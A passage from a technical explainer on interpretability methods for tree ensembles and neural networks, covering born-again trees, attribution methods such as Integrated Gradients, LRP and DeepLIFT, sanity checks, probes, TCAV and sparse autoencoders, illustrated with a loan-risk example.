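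Representative trees stay closer to the original forest. The most representative tree (MRT) is the tree in a forest with the smallest average distance to all the others. The distance can depend on which features two trees test and how near the top they test them. An artificial representative tree (ART) is a new tree that an algorithm grows split by split to be as close as possible to the forest.

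None of these methods guarantees the same decisions as the ensemble. A born-again tree does. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, looked for the smallest single tree that agrees with a forest on every possible input. All the cut-offs in the forest divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest's decision is the same everywhere within a box. The depth of the smallest tree for a region made of several boxes is then

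depth(region) = 0 if every box has the same decision; otherwise 1 + the smallest possible value of max[depth(one part), depth(other part)]

where the minimum is over all the ways to cut the region in two. The algorithm stores the answer for each region, because the same region comes up many times. Even so, ten features with nine cut-offs each make ten billion boxes, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

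Their experiments used small forests of ten trees with at most three levels. These are some of the results for trees with the least possible depth:

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the born-again tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| Average of six datasets | 51 | 567 | 33 |

A single tree that copies a forest exactly can be far harder to read than the forest. Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduced the average from 567 leaves to 227, which is still a lot. Many of these leaves only reproduce the forest's decisions about people who are not in the data or could not exist, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every split that had training cases on only one side. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match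 the forest on every input.

### Which replacement is closest to the forest?

In November 2026, Mairhöfer and colleagues published a comparison of 12 methods for representing a random forest by something simpler. They used 11 kinds of simulated data, where they knew which features mattered, and 67 benchmark datasets. Besides inTrees and the two representative trees, the methods included ordinary surrogate trees, collections of weighted rules such as SIRUS and node harvest, and SLIM, a surrogate tree with a separate regression formula in each leaf. No method was best on every objective. On the benchmark data, these came out ahead:

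| Objective | Predicting numbers | Predicting categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same predictions as the forest | SLIM | inTrees |
| Same features as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Few splits or conditions | ART | ART |
| Accuracy on actual outcomes | SLIM | inTrees |

SLIM's predictions were the closest to the forest's on 23 of the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. It also had few splits, but that count excludes the coefficients in its leaves, which make it harder to read than it looks. Where a plain linear regression does about as well, the paper recommends using that instead.

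Methods that agreed with the forest's predictions often used different features. In two simulations with numerical outcomes, MRT used the features closest to the forest's, but its predictions were the furthest from the forest's. In a simulation where the outcome depended on a combination of two features, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but its features overlapped little with the forest's. The comparison thus gives examples of the main objection to surrogates, which is that two models can produce similar outputs for different reasons.

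A match in features is only weak evidence of a match in reasoning, because the measure doesn't account for how a model uses them. It can also favor large trees that include irrelevant features. In one simulation, the typical MRT had 671 splits and used all 92 features that had no effect on the outcome. If the forest used them too, including them made the MRT faithful to it, but the tree would mislead a reader who wanted to learn what affects the outcome.

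The rankings might change with other settings. Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used recommended or default values and limited the size of the models where they could, which may have worsened some methods' results. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets, and six methods were not tested on categorical data, mostly because the available software did not support it.

Software is also a practical problem. CRAN, the main archive of packages for the statistical language R, removed nodeHarvest in June 2022 and inTrees and sirus in January 2026 because their maintainers left problems unresolved. Old versions can still be downloaded, but Mairhöfer and colleagues had to adapt the inTrees code before it would work with their forests. Many analysts would therefore have trouble installing the leading method for categories.

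### Using trees to explain other models

Because TreeSHAP is fast, analysts also use it to explain models that are not trees. They train a tree ensemble to imitate the model, then run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The ensemble can capture curved relationships and interactions that a linear surrogate would miss, and it doesn't have to be readable because TreeSHAP explains its predictions.

The Shapley values are exact for the ensemble, but they describe the original model only as well as the ensemble imitates it. Suppose a neural network implements the bank's rule, and the imitation is a single tree with one test. The tree predicts 10% without a missed payment and 62% with one. For the applicant with both problems, TreeSHAP gives the missed payment 26 points and the debt nothing, which is correct for the tree but wrong for the network.

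Because Shapley values are linear, the kind of correction that Witter and colleagues use can repair the error:

value for the model = value for the imitation + value for the difference between them

For this applicant, the difference between the network and the tree has marginal Shapley values of −4 for the missed payment and 12 for the debt. Adding these to the tree's marginal values of 26 and 0 gives the network's marginal values of 22 and 12.

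Thies and colleagues' method for interactions works this way, except that its trees approximate the value function instead of the model. Their inputs are coalitions, so each split tests whether a feature is present. Reaching a leaf requires some features to be present and others to be absent, and a formula gives the leaf's exact contribution to any interaction. Features that never appear on the same path have no interaction in the trees, which saves much of the computation.

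The choice between TreeSHAP's two versions matters even more when the trees are a surrogate for another model, such as a neural network. Path-dependent values would partly reflect the order of the surrogate's tests, and the network has no such order. Thies and colleagues extend the interventional version, whose results do not depend on that order.

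## Neural networks: tracing an output back to the input

Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can compute its gradients. Most methods for explaining a network's predictions use gradients or something similar in their place.

### Gradients

A gradient contains one slope for each input. The slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay the same. If we treat the loan rule as a smooth function in which M and D can take any value from 0 to 1, the slopes are

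slope for M = 20 + 40D, slope for D = 40M

so the applicant with both problems has a gradient of 60 for the missed payment and 40 for the debt. A computer gets these numbers by backpropagation, which works from the output back to the inputs and multiplies the slopes along the way. Take the one-unit network that computes 10 + 20M + 40 × ReLU(M + D − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Debt acts only through the unit, whose output counts 40 times, so its slope is 40. The missed payment has the same effect through the unit and adds 20 directly.

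Here the gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either problem alone. The risk falls by 60 points without the missed payment and by 40 without the debt. These slopes add up to 100, but this applicant's risk is only 60 points higher than that of someone with neither problem. The sum is too high because both slopes include the 40 points that are added only when both problems are present.

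Researchers often multiply each slope by the input's value, a method called gradient times input. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value. Both of the applicant's inputs are 1, so the results are still 60 and 40. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this method implicitly compares the case with an input of all zeros.

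Gradients are useless for a decision tree, whose output is flat except where it jumps. They also fail where a network's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0. A bank's model would behave like this if one missed payment raised the predicted risk and a second made no difference.

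In large networks, gradients can also vary erratically between almost identical inputs, which makes heatmaps noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of the input, each with slight random changes.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope for input i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

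Here x is the case, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the distance covered. With the neither-problem applicant as the baseline, M and D both equal α along the line. The slope for M is 20 + 40α, which averages 40, and the slope for D is 40α, which averages 20. These averages add up to 60, the difference in points between the two applicants. The method's attributions always add up to the difference in output between the case and the baseline, a property called completeness. The method also solves the problem of flat regions. In the example above, the slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1.

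If the baseline is "high debt only", D never changes, so the debt gets 0. The slope for M is 60 along the whole path, so the missed payment gets all 60 points. The debt's attribution is 20 with one baseline and 0 with the other, although the two baselines have the same predicted risk.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different results even with the same baseline. A Shapley calculation changes one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients changes them all together. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values also do this, by averaging over many paths.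 The researchers concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

The method needs only gradients, usually at 20 to 300 points along the line. This takes less computation than Shapley values, where a single order of arrival takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. But somebody has to choose the baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. Any pixel that is already black then gets a score of zero, even if it is part of a black cat that the network has recognised.

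Another weakness is that the line passes through inputs that may not exist, such as an applicant with half a missed payment. Suppose a bank used the network 10 + 20M + 40 × ReLU(2M + D − 2). It gives the right risk for all four types of applicant, but for the applicant with both problems, the gradient is now 100 for M and 40 for D, and Integrated Gradients gives 46.7 and 13.3. These scores changed only because the network behaves differently for inputs between 0 and 1.

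### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the inputs. The total stays the same throughout. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give this formula for the share that unit i receives from unit k:

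share = (relevance of k) × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the output of unit i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum covers all the units that feed into k. In the one-unit loan network, the missed payment contributes 20 directly and the unit contributes 40, so they receive 23.3 and 46.7 of the 70 points. The unit divides its share equally. The missed payment ends up with 46.7 and the debt with 23.3.

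This calculation ignores the constants 10 and −1. If they count as inputs, the missed payment gets 60, the debt gets 40 and the constants get −30. That is the same as gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules generally reduce to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Later versions include LRP-ε, which keeps the denominator away from zero, and LRP-γ, which favours positive contributions.

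DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, compares the activity of every unit with its activity on a baseline input. It replaces each slope by a ratio:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

Between the applicant with neither problem and the one with both, the loan unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. Each feature gets 40 × ½ = 20 through the unit, and the missed payment gets another 20 directly. The totals are again 40 for the missed payment and 20 for the other feature, this time from a single backward pass. The ratio also works where the slope is zero. This rule can still hide a feature, for example when the network takes the smaller of two inputs, so Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

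Both methods need the weights and activity of every layer, and a suitable rule for each kind of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues mainly object that two networks that give the same output for every input can get different attributions. For example, the bank's second network could compute its unit in two steps, as ReLU(ReLU(2M − 1) + D − 1), without changing the output for any M and D between 0 and 1.

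| Method (missed payment, high debt) | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100, 40 | 100, 40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 46.7, 13.3 | 46.7, 13.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 46.7, 13.3 | 40, 20 |

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that have this property, though the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP does not.

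### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps of the last convolutional layer, which tend to respond to whole parts of objects. The method has two steps:

weight of map k = average, over the grid, of the slope of the class score with respect to map k

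heatmap = ReLU(Σ weight of map k × map k)

Suppose the class is "dog", a map for floppy ears has a weight of 0.5, and a map for whiskers has a weight of −0.2. A cell with an ear activity of 4 and a whisker activity of 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with only whiskers gets a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against the class.

The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the network VGG-16, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input image. But Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marks whichever animal the user asks about, whereas several finer-grained methods give almost the same picture for both. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. The method works less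 well on earlier layers, and it can't explain the loan network, which has no feature maps.

### Randomising the network

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any network. They proposed two tests. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmaps change. The other compares heatmaps from a normal network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images. If the heatmaps hardly differ, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

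Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU and produces crisp images, failed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, probably because both methods multiply by the image itself. But the signs of the attributions changed so much that their rank correlation with the original attributions fell to zero almost immediately.

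Later work cast doubt on the failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that if an image contains only a handwritten digit, correct heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit. They therefore designed tasks with a known right answer that a random network would miss. In one, each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They showed this only with example images, but it suggests that the original failure depended partly on the task.

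In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that pure noise gets an excellent score on the weight test, since two noisy heatmaps are never alike. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the lake will remain irrelevant. When they covered parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Most of these researchers had helped develop LRP, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that. The weight test can still expose a method that ignores the network, but it is a poor way to rank the others.

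### Newer tests, including language models

LRP still does best in some comparisons of heatmaps. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the right object 56% of the time with plain gradients, 79% with SmoothGrad and 84% with a version of LRP-γ tuned for the purpose. Such tests assume that the network bases its output on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaves also got credit, perhaps because the network did use them. They are equally wary of tests that remove pixels, since the output may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

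Retraining can change an attribution too. *Signal or noise* found that networks trained to classify electrocardiograms from different random starting points all performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect similar attributions, but that principle covers only networks that compute the same function, which equally accurate networks may not do. The disagreement may therefore come from differences between the networks as much as from flaws in the methods. Either way, a doctor trying to learn which part of a heartbeat matters would get a different answer from each network.

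*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises another problem with gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. These methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. For example, if a bank's income figures include seasonal swings, a model might subtract a measure of the season, even though the season itself is unrelated to who will default. Assigning importance to the season accurately describes the model, but is misleading if the aim is to find out what causes default.

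Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an analyst needs a new attribution for every token of the answer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up over these steps. Another problem is that removing words, as LIME does, may leave text that makes no sense.

Averaging along a path seems to help here. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scored attributions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by how much masking the top-ranked tokens disrupted the answer and how well those tokens could restore it.

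| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 8.7 | 14.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 29.2 | 61.6 |
| Film reviews | 1.7 | 11.1 |

The paper's own method scored higher than both. LRP has also done well on language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested whether changing the tokens with the highest attributions would fix 60 failures on four benchmarks. With two versions of LRP, changing about two tokens fixed every failure, while plain gradients missed some.

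Rankings like these depend on how the test alters the text. *ICE* (2026) found this in several languages, both for gradients and for attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. Gradients were more faithful than attention for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), but slightly less faithful for another in German.

Researchers who study the internals of language models also use gradient times input, but they call it attribution patching. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), they rediscovered the method and renamed it.

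### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, but they expected the methods to agree on the most important features, their order and their signs.

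Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The table applies them to the loan applicant, comparing the plain gradient (60 and 40) and the path-dependent Shapley values of the debt-first tree (13 and 21) against Integrated Gradients (40 and 20).

| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | Debt-first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features in common | 1 | 1 |
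| Rank agreement | same feature in the same position | 0 or 1 for each feature: 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | top features in common with the same sign | 1 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | same position and same sign | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | order of a chosen set of features | 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 1 | 0 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on all six measures, although the gradient gives the debt twice as many points as Integrated Gradients does. The measures therefore miss some differences that would matter to an applicant.

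The study ran LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on the same predictions. The data covered criminal defendants (seven features), German loan applicants (20 features), news articles and photographs. On a neural network for the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple people. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but these two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This is unsurprising because only the second group multiplies gradients by the input or its distance from a baseline.

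Disagreement was worse for news articles, where rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used patches of the image. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared on single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Some of the higher scores mean little because the defendants' data had only seven features, so two random lists of the top five would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

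Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

### An impossibility theorem

An applicant who wants a lower risk needs to know how the model responds to changes in the debt. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear, cannot guarantee an answer. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

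The theorem fixes a case, a feature, a baseline and a distance δ. It then takes any two ways, g₀ and g₁, in which the output might change as the feature moves up to δ in either direction. Someone sees only the attributions and has to decide whether the model follows g₀ or g₁. Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing g₀, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing g₁, each for the least favourable model of its kind. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

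specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ for both, so no rule can do better than guessing. This assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values around the case, with some of the baseline more than δ away. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that follow g₀ or g₁ within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can behave this way, but linear models cannot.

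Suppose debt were the model's only feature and could take any value from 0 to 1. The applicant has a debt of 0.5, and the baseline is 0. In the first model, the risk rises steadily from 10% at no debt to 30% at the maximum. In the second, it rises from 10% to 30% at a debt of 0.25 and then falls, passing 20% at 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 10 points to debt in both models, but paying off a little of the debt would lower the risk in the first and raise it in the second. The gradient shows this difference, since it is 20 in the first model and −40 in the second.

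The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution informative about nearby changes. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, and it concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work well on networks used in practice.

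Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test may have been unusually hard because it used single pixels, which rarely matter much.

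They propose changing the feature and running the model again instead. They calculate that for a fairly smooth model with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. The loan applicant needs only one extra run, with the debt set to 0.

### Different questions, or models trained to agree

One reply to the disagreement problem is that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually ill-posed, because each follows from its own assumptions. In the loan example, the gradient's 40 points for the debt describe a change to one applicant, while Integrated Gradients' 20 points are a share of the gap between two applicants. But this distinction only helps people who know what they want to measure, and most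 practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study had no principled way to choose.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, took another approach and trained networks so that the methods would agree. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two methods

where λ sets the importance of agreement. Disagreement falls as the two sets of attributions become more correlated, both in their values and in their ranks. The two methods were plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On California house prices, their pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On data about electricity prices, the cost was less than two percentage points of accuracy.

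The improvement probably comes from making the network more linear. If a slope is the same everywhere, measuring it at one point gives the same result as averaging it along a path. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a model more interpretable. The training also doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, and it could remove something the model needs. For the linear surrogate 6 + 40M + 20D, gradients and Integrated Gradients from the baseline with neither problem both give 40 for M and 20 for D, but the surrogate has lost the interaction between debt and missed payments.

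## Neural networks: examining internal representations

An attribution shows how much credit each input gets for a network's answer, but not how the network computes that answer. To find out, researchers examine the values inside the network. Many call this work mechanistic interpretability, though they disagree about what "mechanistic" covers. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. They divide the methods into those that only observe a network and those that also change it. Researchers can find that a network contains some information by observing it, but they have to change the network to learn whether it uses that information.

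### Activations, and neurons with several jobs

An activation is the output of one unit for one input. In the one-unit loan network, the unit's activation is 1 for applicants with both problems and 0 for everyone else, so "missed payment and high debt" fully describes when it is active.

Larger networks are harder to describe. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of block. Attention blocks combine information from different tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. "Neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP block. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 458,752 of them. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example, from an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

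The usual explanation is superposition. If a network needs more concepts than it has neurons, it can represent each concept as a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons, and let the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons represent three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | 0 | 1 |
| Hebrew | 0.6 | 0.8 |

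Neuron 1 responds to both legal text and Hebrew, so its activation alone can't distinguish them. Even the activations of both neurons, (0.6, 0.8), could come from either Hebrew or a mixture of legal text and DNA. But if each kind of text is rare, Hebrew alone is much more likely than the mixture. Anthropic's researchers make this argument in their Transformer Circuits Thread, and their experiments with small models showed that superposition can arise in training when the useful concepts are rare.

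Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, rejected this explanation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function and gain related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

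In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the increase, but the estimate also depends on the cutoff below which the analyst ignores activations and on what counts as one job.

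Deciding whether a neuron has "one job" is somewhat less arbitrary if we look at its effects. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

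### Probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. An analyst collects labelled examples, runs them through the network, records the activations at one layer, trains the classifier on them and tests it on new examples. Most probes are linear:

probability of the property = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, allowed their probes to use only k neurons and varied k to see how widely a language model spreads each property.

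If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can read, but the network may not use it. In the loan network, a probe that predicts high debt whenever the single unit is active will be correct for 90% of applicants, and so will one that predicts a missed payment. Neither label is correct, because the unit detects the combination of high debt and a missed payment.

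Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists probing among the methods that can give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Two useful controls are to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and to train a classifier directly on the input. If either does as well as the original probe, the probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the network learned.

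For monitoring, a probe's accuracy may be enough. A company that wants to detect harmful requests needs a probe that identifies them reliably, and it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the same signal.

### Concept directions and TCAV

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the space of activations. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses such a direction to ask whether a concept affects the output. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, an analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. The direction v points towards the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the analyst then calculates how quickly the zebra score rises as the activations move along v:

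sensitivity = v · (gradient of the class score with respect to the activations)

TCAV score = (zebra photographs with positive sensitivity) / (all zebra photographs)

If 80 of 100 photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A random direction can also get a high score by chance, so the analyst repeats the test with many sets of random images and checks that the scores for stripes differ significantly from those for random concepts.

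The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the effect. For example, if the activations of the smooth loan rule are M and D themselves, moving towards high debt raises the risk of applicants who have missed a payment and does not change the risk of the others. The TCAV score across all applicants is therefore 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the effect of debt were 0.4 points instead of 40.

The direction may also mix concepts that occur together. Suppose an analyst takes the average activations of applicants with high debt and subtracts the average activations of applicants with low debt. The result is 0.6 for M and 1 for D, because 80% of the high-debt group and 20% of the low-debt group have missed a payment. Moving in this direction raises everyone's predicted risk, including that of people for whom debt has no effect, so the TCAV score rises to 1.

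TCAV supports a stronger claim than a probe because it shows that the output is sensitive to a direction. But someone first has to think of the concept and collect examples of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being given any concepts. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the dictionary's directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction. Training minimises

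average of [(squared distance between h and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)]

where λ sets the penalty for using many or strong features. In the example with three kinds of text, the activations (0.6, 0.8) have two perfect reconstructions. One uses Hebrew with strength 1, and the other uses legal text with strength 0.6 and DNA with strength 0.8. The penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours Hebrew. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for Hebrew is 0.95 instead of 1. A design called TopK avoids this by keeping a fixed number of features for each input instead of penalising their strengths.

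A feature here means one of the dictionary's directions, not an input such as debt. Features start out unlabelled, so an analyst or a language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and proposes a description, such as "legal terminology". A second model can then test the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also recommends testing the description on near misses, because a description that fits the best examples may fit unrelated features equally well.

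A dictionary can divide concepts in unexpected ways, splitting one concept among several features or letting a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one. For example, a feature for "French cities" might stay inactive for Paris because a "Paris" feature activates instead. An inactive feature therefore does not prove that the concept is absent.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

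Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They set each sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the correct number of features. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions (one recovered 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

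When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions while the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. TopK's success may also depend on knowing how many directions are active. In a separate synthetic experiment from Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, its recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of features it kept rose from 20 to 50.

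Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they also trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
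| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts. But the label "partly random" covers quite different restrictions. In the mildest, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That leaves room for a learned component of size 0.6, so these SAEs may have learned more than the label suggests.

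The features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. In the loan example, two audits of the same network could similarly give the applicant different lists of concepts. Features that recur are more trustworthy, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence doesn't show that a feature's description is right.

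On practical tasks, simpler methods often do as well as SAEs or better. In one benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B towards answering in a chosen language, adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked best at different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. For text classification, SAE features beat an ordinary probe in one study where the probe used only the last token's activations, but in another study much of their apparent advantage disappeared when the probe could also combine information from all the tokens.

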